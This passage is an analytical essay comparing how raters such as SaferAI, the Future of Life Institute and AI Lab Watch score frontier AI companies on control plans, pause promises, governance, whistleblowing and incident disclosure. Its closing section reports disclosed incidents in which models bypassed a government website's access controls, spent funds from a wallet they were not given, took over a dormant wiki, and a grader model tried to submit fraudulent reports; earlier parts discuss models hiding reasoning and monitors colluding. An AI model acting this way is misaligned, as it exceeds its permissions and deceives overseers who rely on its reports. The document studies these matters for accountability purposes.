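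Google DeepMind has updated its framework since SaferAI's assessment. The September 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues scored, set no criteria for how much misalignment risk would be acceptable. The Future of Life Institute reports that the April 2026 version treats automated AI research as a misalignment risk, with a threshold that signals a danger of severe harm. That version also sets a lower, early-warning threshold for a model's ability to act unnoticed (stealth) and to understand its own circumstances (situational awareness).

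If a model reaches the lower threshold, Google DeepMind will consider the dangers of using it internally for high-risk work and add safeguards if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. An internal governance body decides what is acceptable before an external release. For all nine companies, including Google DeepMind, the institute found no published numerical limit on the chance that control or alignment would fail. Outsiders can therefore see more of how Google DeepMind will decide, but still cannot predict the result.

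### What would count as a credible plan

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that no company had shown "a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control". The July 2026 grading sheet explains in some detail what the institute wants from a strategy. A company should:

- have research agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon
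- show that it could detect a misaligned system and reliably keep it from escaping human control, and have rules for responding to serious warning signs
- say clearly when it would halt development or deployment
- have a roadmap for defending itself against terrorists and state hackers before it builds critically dangerous systems
- explain how it would govern superintelligent systems, stop insiders from using them to seize political power, and share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment

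An A also requires "quantitative safeguards". Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one chance in a hundred million per year would be one example.

No company can honestly meet the demand for a research agenda that is highly likely to succeed, because nobody knows how to solve these problems. The institute could reply that the companies say they may build systems that pose these problems within a few years, and that a company that does not know how to control a system has a good reason not to build it. The demand is fair as a judgment on the industry, but it is less useful for comparing companies because all of them fail to meet it.

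A company could have a credible plan for preventing loss of control without having solved the problem. It could state what evidence it needs before giving a model more freedom to act, when it expects to have that evidence, and what it will do if it does not get it. For example, it might promise not to let models run AI research unsupervised until outside experts agree that its monitoring can catch sabotage. Such a plan would protect people even if its safety research failed, as long as the company kept its promise.

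SaferAI's criterion requires only credible plans to develop assurance processes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon each scored 25%, the highest score any company received. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to finish these processes before their models came close to critical capabilities. A deadline tied to model capabilities would be easy to add to the criterion and to check.

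The institute's list also covers much more than control. By its criteria, a company that could reliably correct and stop its models would still have an incomplete strategy if it had no policy on unemployment. Sharing benefits matters, but grading it together with control makes it harder to tell which companies are closest to preventing a loss of control.

### Whether two reviewers would agree

Two reviewers could probably agree on whether a company had written these things down, but would find it much harder to agree on whether the plan would work, because that depends on how difficult they think the problem is. A reviewer who expects today's methods to improve steadily might find several overlapping protections credible, while one who thinks control requires a theoretical breakthrough would not find even a detailed plan convincing.

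One reviewer on the panel called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", although the Future of Life Institute had found no explicit strategy at Anthropic for ensuring control or alignment. Several reviewers said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The scale allows an F for a company that "increases catastrophic-risk exposure", so a reviewer who thought either company did this could justify giving it an F. Another reviewer could justify a C, which requires only general preparedness and a research focus.

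The published average would not show such a split. If two reviewers gave a company a C and one gave it an F, the average would be about 1.3 on the institute's scale, which is a D+. The company would get the same grade if all three reviewers gave it a D+. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

Other raters have also reached different conclusions about companies' plans. In its planning category, AI Lab Watch assessed whether a company was preparing for the possibility that dangerous capabilities would appear soon and that safety would be difficult. It gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI zero, while SaferAI gave all three equal marks for their plans.

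SaferAI's researchers check one another's scores, but agreement reached through discussion does not show that an outsider using the same checklist would give the same scores. A rater could easily test this by having two people score the same plans separately and publishing how often they agreed.

### What published research shows

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their stronger records in research and in supporting outside researchers. It counted publications from 2023 to May 2026 that were relevant to extreme risks.

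| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures show which companies contribute to the field, but they are weak evidence of whether a company's own models are safer. A company can publish a method and never use it, and a rival can adopt the method after reading the paper. A paper might also report that a model deceives people, which is valuable to know but doesn't suggest that the model is safe. The count gives minor papers the same weight as major advances.

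AI Lab Watch scored safety research separately from preventing scheming. It gave companies credit for publishing research because this could improve safety at other companies. Anthropic scored 68% for boosting safety research and 3% for preventing scheming. These scores contributed about 9.5 and 0.6 points to its overall score of 27. Stein-Perlman evidently thought that a company could be the best in the industry at studying the problem and still be almost unprepared for it.

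Support for outside researchers has the same limitation. Google DeepMind runs a research fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic offers four-month fellowships with funding and mentors. The Index also notes that DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba give researchers deep access to models by publishing weights. That access helps outsiders study how models work, but publishing weights can also count against a company under the safeguards criteria.

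Research is better evidence of safety when a company applies it to its own models and reports what went wrong. OpenAI gave the institute an example of this. It advises developers to be careful about rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning in training, because the model might learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI then discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models. It fixed the problem and said it had found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A rater can learn more about OpenAI's models from this disclosure than from a count of its papers.

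### "Detection is not prevention"

Two of the companies' main lines of research aim to discover what a model is doing and why. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, while others read its chain of thought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented interpretability as a race against increasingly intelligent models in a 2025 essay described by the Future of Life Institute. He set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems".

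One of the Index's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention", that "most" problems does not mean all problems, and that studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. The Medicare breach supports the first point, because OpenAI documented the break-in far too late to prevent it.

Companies can answer that detection makes prevention possible, because a developer that finds a hidden goal before release can retrain the model or decide not to use it. The value of a detection method therefore depends on when it finds a problem and how the company responds. A rater could ask whether the company runs the check before giving a model access to important systems, and which results would make it withhold that access.

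The objection about "most" problems is harder to answer. Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of finding each serious flaw, independently of the others. If a model has five such flaws, the tool will miss at least one about 41% of the time. Whether this matters depends on what other protections there are against serious harm. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman has argued for continuous testing and overlapping protections, so that one might catch a flaw another misses. This helps as long as the protections do not all miss the same kinds of flaw.

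The complaint that researchers ignore the setting is fair for interpretability alone, but not for all of the companies' work, since Shah and colleagues also recommend limiting a model's access and monitoring it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would look for partial understanding that helps with particular tasks. It reported progress in drawing out a model's hidden goals and in suppressing its awareness of its situation. If researchers can suppress that awareness reliably, good behaviour in tests will become stronger evidence.

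One reviewer called reading a model's reasoning "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" that companies sell as a view of what the model really thinks. OpenAI partly concedes this in its advice about training, which assumes that written reasoning can become misleading. But an imperfect method can still be useful. A company could measure how often its monitoring catches known examples of bad behaviour and publish the result for each new model. If the figure fell, outsiders would know that the method was becoming less reliable.

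Another comment from the panel was that alignment is an inadequate main strategy because some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, come from models that are too compliant. This seems to be partly a disagreement about what "alignment" means. Many researchers would call it an alignment failure when a model flatters a suicidal user, since its developer did not intend that. A model that obeys a hacker is being misused. Neither kind of harm is a good reason to neglect the risk that models will stop obeying anyone.

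### Safety cases

Raters could ask for a safety case instead of a general plan. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose a developer wants a model to do AI research inside the company for six months. Its main claim would be that this use keeps the chance of losing control below its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that it could make:

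- The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause the harm (an inability argument).
- The company's protections would prevent the harm even if the model had those abilities (a control argument).
- The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (an alignment argument).

Inability is the easiest of these to test, but as with misuse, the argument weakens as models improve. A control argument does not require the company to trust the model, but the company must show that its protections would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. An alignment argument depends on predicting how the model will behave when it matters, so it faces the earlier problem that good behaviour in tests may not last.

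One important advantage of a safety case over a plan is that raters can judge whether an argument about an existing model holds, rather than guess whether the company will solve a problem in the future. If two raters disagree, each can point to the step they doubt. For example, one might accept that the protections work but think the company tested them too gently, and the company would then know what to improve.

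According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind already requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, which could serve much the same purpose. These reports set out the threats it considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, its protections and its overall judgment of the risk.

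The assumptions are often the weakest part of a company's safety argument. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind the highest score, 50%, for recognising that assurance depends on assumptions, such as those about a model's tendencies, but the company did not set out the assumptions behind any particular process. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. A control argument might assume that a monitoring model will not cooperate with the model it monitors. If the company does not state this assumption, outsiders may not know to check it.

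Safety cases have drawbacks too. The company writes its own case and has a commercial reason to make it persuasive. It may remove details from the public version. The company also needs to state how much risk is acceptable, and none of the companies has given a number. A case for one model in one setting doesn't cover the next model, so a company that releases models every few months would have to keep rewriting it.

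If raters gave marks simply for having a safety case, companies would soon produce long documents that proved very little. Raters should give more credit to a company that admits a gap in its safety case, and keeps the model out of use until it has closed the gap, than to one that confidently claims its model is safe without stating its assumptions.

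## Who can stop a release, and who checks the company

A company that finds a gap in its safety case still has to decide whether to hold the model back, perhaps while a rival prepares its own launch. A threshold matters only if someone is willing and able to act on it, so raters score how companies make decisions as well as how they test and protect their models. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to accept it, which helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

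OpenAI says its staff compile a model's test results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from several parts of the company. If the group finds that the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group advises whether they are sufficient. For instance, the group found that one version of GPT-5 had reached the "High" level and needed safeguards before release.

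But the group only advises OpenAI's leaders, who can reject its recommendations or decide without it, although a committee of the board can reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group. The group would then make the decisions itself, and OpenAI would need someone else to check it. A smaller change would be to publish how often the leaders overrule the group, and why.

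Nine of the twelve companies that SaferAI assessed scored 50% or more for having a defined procedure for approving or refusing a model. Senior executives, who also have to consider revenue and competitors, usually make the final decision.

### How promises to pause changed

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required protections are not in place. METR lists such promises among the common elements of safety frameworks. No company scored above 50% on SaferAI's criterion for them.

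Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each got that 50%, for different reasons. OpenAI promised to halt development at its "Critical" level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta promised to stop development if its protections failed, but only for threats that its model would "uniquely enable". xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

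These scores predate the largest change, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Later versions kept that basic structure until version 3.0.

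Version 3.0 lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The lists differ greatly for a model that could automate the work of a top research team. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and public reports on the results.

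Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but the promise applies only to "highly capable" ones, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It covers two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
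- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

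The earlier promise was also conditional. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from the previous version under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 turned this exception into the general rule. In it, Anthropic describes the old policy as a commitment to acceptable risk regardless of what other developers did, which makes that policy sound firmer than it was.

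Anthropic also kept or added some promises that do not depend on competitors. It promises to maintain or strengthen its current protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If it heavily redacts a public risk report on a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI did not do when they weakened their frameworks in 2025.

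In February 2025, xAI's draft said the company would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, the text said only that xAI "may" do so. Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils that could review the company's response to a dangerous model. The September 2025 version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the company still had not identified who decides.

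The table sets out the terms at the four companies that, according to the institute, have weakened their promises to pause.

| Company | Promise to stop | How competitors affect it | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Delays highly capable models in the two situations above | Their progress and protections determine whether the promise applies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and a trust |
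| OpenAI (April 2025) | Halts development at "Critical" | Riskier releases by others can lead OpenAI to adjust its safeguards | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 and April 2026) | Releases a model to the public only after finding the remaining risk acceptable | Since September 2025, it can justify a release by how little risk the model adds to that from competitors | An unnamed governance body |
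| Meta (July 2025 and April 2026) | In 2025, promised to stop development if protections failed | In 2025, counted only threats that its model would "uniquely enable" | The Chief AI Officer |

The evidence of weakening is stronger for Anthropic, which explains its own retreat in its policy, than for the other three companies. For those, the Index relies on the judgment of one reviewer, who wrote that OpenAI had rolled back commitments, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its promise to pause, and Meta had also backslid. OpenAI's promise to halt at "Critical" is still in its framework, so "weakened" describes its position better than "abandoned".

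### Why a company might follow its competitors down

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice produces a bad result for everyone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The employee who led the rewrite said another reason was that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

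The argument depends on marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to existing risk. In an invented example, two companies have equally capable models, and the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 0.1% if both have safeguards, 5% if only one does, and 5.5% if neither does. Once the first company has dropped its safeguards, the second can truthfully say that dropping its own would add only half a percentage point. Yet the two decisions together raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

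The raters' main objection is that if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the next to lower its own. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel wants companies to treat the promise to pause as binding whatever their competitors do. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar ones within months, so a looser policy could probably spread the same way.

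OpenAI's clause has more conditions than the others. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' releases only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'. The last condition sets a minimum that falls whenever a competitor's safeguards get worse.

The marginal argument is also more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. Safeguards prevent less misuse when attackers can turn to a competitor's model. But a model that escapes human control is dangerous by itself, and a second one at another company adds to the danger. A careless competitor is therefore a poor reason to release a model that might be uncontrollable, unless the release would somehow make the competitor's model safer.

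In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of them would pause only if several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has said what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended. A joint pause would solve the collective action problem, but companies that will pause only jointly have made no promise about what they will do otherwise.

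Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This liability may push companies towards vaguer promises, because a company that promises little has less to violate.

Anthropic has a good argument against promising an unlimited pause that its competitors could ignore. That argument still allows a more modest promise, such as a three-month pause during which the company would publish its evidence and ask governments to act. Raters could give partial credit for a conditional promise if outsiders can check the condition and the company names some protections it will never drop. Anthropic's promise on chemical and biological weapons comes close to meeting that standard, but its two promises to delay fall short because they depend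 on its private assessment of its competitors.

### Risk officers, boards and auditors

The median governance score in SaferAI's ratings was 20%. A company could reach 75% by copying the best practice on each criterion. The gap is large because those practices are spread across different companies.

| What SaferAI looks for | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | Eight at 25% or below |
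| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Meta at 25%, the rest at 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Nine at 0%, so the median is 0% |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic at 25%, the rest at 10% or below |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic at 75%, OpenAI at 50% |

Anthropic had the highest overall governance score, at 49%, followed by G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 11%. Two of the best practices in the table come from G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, so they match SaferAI's criteria, as one would expect. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious rules because they face less pressure to carry them out.

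Anthropic's risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, has several jobs that can conflict. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives staff reports that the company has broken it. Risk managers usually separate the "first line", which makes decisions, from the "second line", which advises and challenges. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the officer belongs to. Anthropic reduces the conflict by also letting staff report to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

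The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under version 3.0, the board and the trust must explicitly approve a risk report if marginal risk played a major part in the decision to go ahead. This gives the board and the trust a veto in the situation critics fear most. But Anthropic does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major part. If the two executives do, they also control when the veto applies.

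Board oversight is harder to judge at other companies. OpenAI's board committee can reverse a decision, but this power is useful only if its members learn of the decision in time. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the company does not say whether the board can block a release. The Index found no oversight body in xAI's August 2025 framework. xAI also wrote there that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks shown by a particular test.

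An auditor can check whether a company followed its rules or whether the rules worked. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Index calls this review an improvement on earlier commitments, although Stelling and colleagues had already credited Anthropic for it under the previous version. OpenAI requires outside audits of its security for models at the "High" level, but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind and Meta describe no audits in their current frameworks.

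Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its requirements on safety frameworks. This would fill part of the gap, but a company can make a compliance audit easier to pass by weakening its commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

### Protection for staff who report problems

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored a dangerous test result. The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The items are based on international standards, with some additions specific to AI. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, and the other four companies averaged 0.5 or less.

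The leading companies do best on what staff can report and how. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all protect people who report violations of the company's safety framework. They do much worse on what happens after a report. No company promises to watch for retaliation in the year after an investigation, and none measures whether its system works. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their full policies. Google's score is based largely on its answers to the institute's survey, so its employees' protections are harder for outsiders to check.

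SaferAI reached very different results for two of these companies because it read only their frameworks. It gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up and OpenAI only 25%. xAI's framework promises whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies. OpenAI's framework does not promise to protect staff from retaliation, but the company's separate policy on raising concerns does, and the Index gave that part of the policy full marks. For whistleblowing, the wider search for evidence is fairer, since a promise protects employees equally well whichever document contains it.

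The Index also considers how companies have treated people who spoke out. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI, citing sexual discrimination, dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. An engineer claims Google DeepMind unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work, but Google disputes his claim. The Index also lists a retaliation claim against Google that a tribunal later rejected.

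None of these disputes was about a catastrophic risk. They may show how a company responds to dissent in general, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to an engineer who reported that a model had failed a weapons test. An absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence. The institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that nobody outside has heard from them.

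California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks and to send monthly updates to those who use it. It also protects employees who report these risks to the authorities. Raters should therefore give most of their credit for protections that go beyond the law, such as an appeal to someone outside management.

### Whether legal form deserves points

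The Index considers whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The other companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, are ordinary businesses or divisions of them.

When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, one critic objected that its governance scores depended too much on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. He argued that being a public benefit corporation only makes a company harder to sue in practice. It would change little at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has so much control that shareholders would be unlikely to win a lawsuit anyway. He thought that older companies such as Google and Microsoft had more internal constraints on their leaders than start-ups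 did, and he complained that the scorecard gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. A rater who had given xAI points for its legal form would have been rewarding a constraint the company could remove without outsiders noticing.

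Legal form can still matter when it gives someone outside management real power. Anthropic's trust can choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority, though a large enough majority of stockholders can change this. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company, and the committee that oversees safety belongs to the foundation. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. Raters should give points for the power to appoint and dismiss a company's leaders, and for how hard that power is to remove, rather than for the name of the legal form.

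SaferAI's criteria are closer to what the critic wanted. They include a risk officer and internal audit, and under them Anthropic gets credit for its trust as an oversight body but no points for being a public benefit corporation. But they don't settle his claim about older companies, because Google DeepMind's 11% reflects how little governance its framework describes, and Google may have strong internal checks that the framework leaves out.

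## Whether the criteria measure safety or paperwork

Readers cannot tell from SaferAI's scores whether Google DeepMind lacks internal checks or has them but leaves them out of its framework. Many other published scores have the same problem, and how much it matters depends on what each criterion measures.

### Promise, practice, quality and outcome

A company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities is different from its practice of running the tests, the quality of those tests (whether they are good enough to find a danger), and the outcome (whether anyone gets hurt).

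| What a criterion measures | Example | Where raters score it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The company says it will test every model for help with weapons | All 65 of SaferAI's criteria; the Index's Safety Frameworks domain |
| Practice | It tested the model it has just released | The Index's Risk Assessment domain; much of AI Lab Watch |
| Quality | The tests would have found a dangerous ability | AI Lab Watch and the Index's graders, as far as published evidence allows |
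| Outcome | Nobody used the model to build a weapon | The Index, through safety benchmarks and reported incidents |

About 20 of the Index's 37 indicators mainly measure practices, ten mainly measure promises and six mainly measure outcomes. Only one, on whether outside experts have reviewed the company's safety tests, mainly measures quality. Another reader might classify a few differently. The indicator on whistleblowing policies, for example, measures how good a promise is, so it could count as quality. Graders can also take quality into account anywhere, because they mark whole domains rather than single indicators.

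Four of the six outcome indicators are benchmarks, so they show how a model behaved in a test rather than what happened in the world. The other two cover safety incidents and how companies have treated staff who spoke out.

Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company would therefore score well for defining clear capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It would also score well for promising an outside audit even if it then picked an auditor with little expertise.

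Outcomes matter most, but catastrophes are too rare to grade companies by. Suppose one company has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.2% chance. The riskier company would still have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, against 99% for the safer company, so such a record would hardly help a rater tell them apart.

### The careful company that says little

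A developer could test every model thoroughly, and twice delay a release because of the results, but publish only a short framework saying that it "may" run tests "as appropriate". SaferAI would give a much higher score to a rival that published 40 pages of firm commitments, with named officers and regular audits, and ignored them whenever a launch was due.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They defend their criteria by saying they chose practices that companies ought to document in public. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but the researchers consider that exposure part of a framework's purpose.

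That justifies marking the secretive company down for accountability, since outsiders cannot hold it to any commitment, but it is a poor reason to think its models are more dangerous. A regulator who used the scores to decide which of the two companies to inspect first could be badly misled.

The Index would probably narrow the gap. The careful company could describe its tests in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and its model might do well on benchmarks. Its rival would lose marks if it released a model without publishing any test results. But the institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it admits it finds poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. It adds that its focus on documentation may undervalue things like safety culture.

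### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include transparency about a model's capabilities and risk assessments. According to Stelling and colleagues, it had also committed in its framework to share evaluation results, although that framework was still a draft.

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether they pointed to a need for more safeguards. Outsiders could not answer either question. If Hendrycks was right, xAI ran the tests but broke its promise to report them.

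SaferAI takes a framework at face value, so the missing card could not lower xAI's score. Stelling and colleagues mention the case only to illustrate the limits of their method. A rater who wanted broken promises to count could cap a commitment's score at, say, 25% once there was clear evidence that the company had ignored it.

xAI published its first model card that August, together with its final framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* judged the card disappointing and thought the framework would reduce risk very little. It objected most to the limit on how often a model may lie on the MASK test, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI could keep that promise to the letter and learn little about whether its model might escape control.

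xAI's reporting has since improved. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the company now says on its website that it publishes a detailed card for each frontier model. A rater can therefore give xAI credit for reporting its tests, but the quality of those tests needs a separate mark. The Index's panel still found them weak in July 2026.

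### The White House commitments

One missing card is little evidence of how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest check so far. It covers sixteen companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The paper breaks these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording.

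They used only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of them scored every indicator for every company separately, and the whole group then settled the disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%. Two people answering by coin flip would agree on about 240. So even yes-or-no questions left considerable room for judgment.

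The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, one of the worst results. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one passage, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) The score was based on three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest at 67%, while eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

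A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the scores do not show that companies kept about half of their promises. For all but one of the eight commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about security. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Some of the zeros went to companies that largely do not develop models and may have few weights to protect.

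Some of the high marks are equally doubtful. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that generate either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so here they measured whether a practice existed but not how good it was.

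They recommend that future commitments be precise and include a way for the public to check them, such as a report six months later on what each company did. This would take a company little effort and would turn many of the uncertain zeros into clear answers.

### OpenAI's 19 incidents

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they could give raters some of the missing evidence about outcomes. Most of the recent ones come from OpenAI itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a procedure for disclosing cases in which the company's models misbehave. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators assess whether the company should publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives target times of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex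 cases have no deadline.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and as with the Medicare breach, OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent some of the money, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found.

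A rater could mark OpenAI down for these failures or up for admitting them. Doing only one creates a bad incentive.

Suppose one company's agents misbehave seriously 40 times in a year, and the company finds and publishes 30 of the cases. Another company's agents misbehave seriously 200 times, and it finds and publishes 10. A rater who deducted a mark for each published case would deduct three times as many from the first company, although the second company's agents misbehave five times as often. The easiest way for a company to raise its score would be to stop looking for misbehavior. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If the new monitoring works, OpenAI will probably find more cases even if its models behave better.

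Giving credit for each disclosure has the opposite fault, because a company could publish many minor incidents and hold back the serious one. OpenAI's procedure is voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so the company is free to do this. OpenAI said its first reports were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

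There is already some evidence of selective disclosure. OpenAI's staff knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and the company chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders published them.

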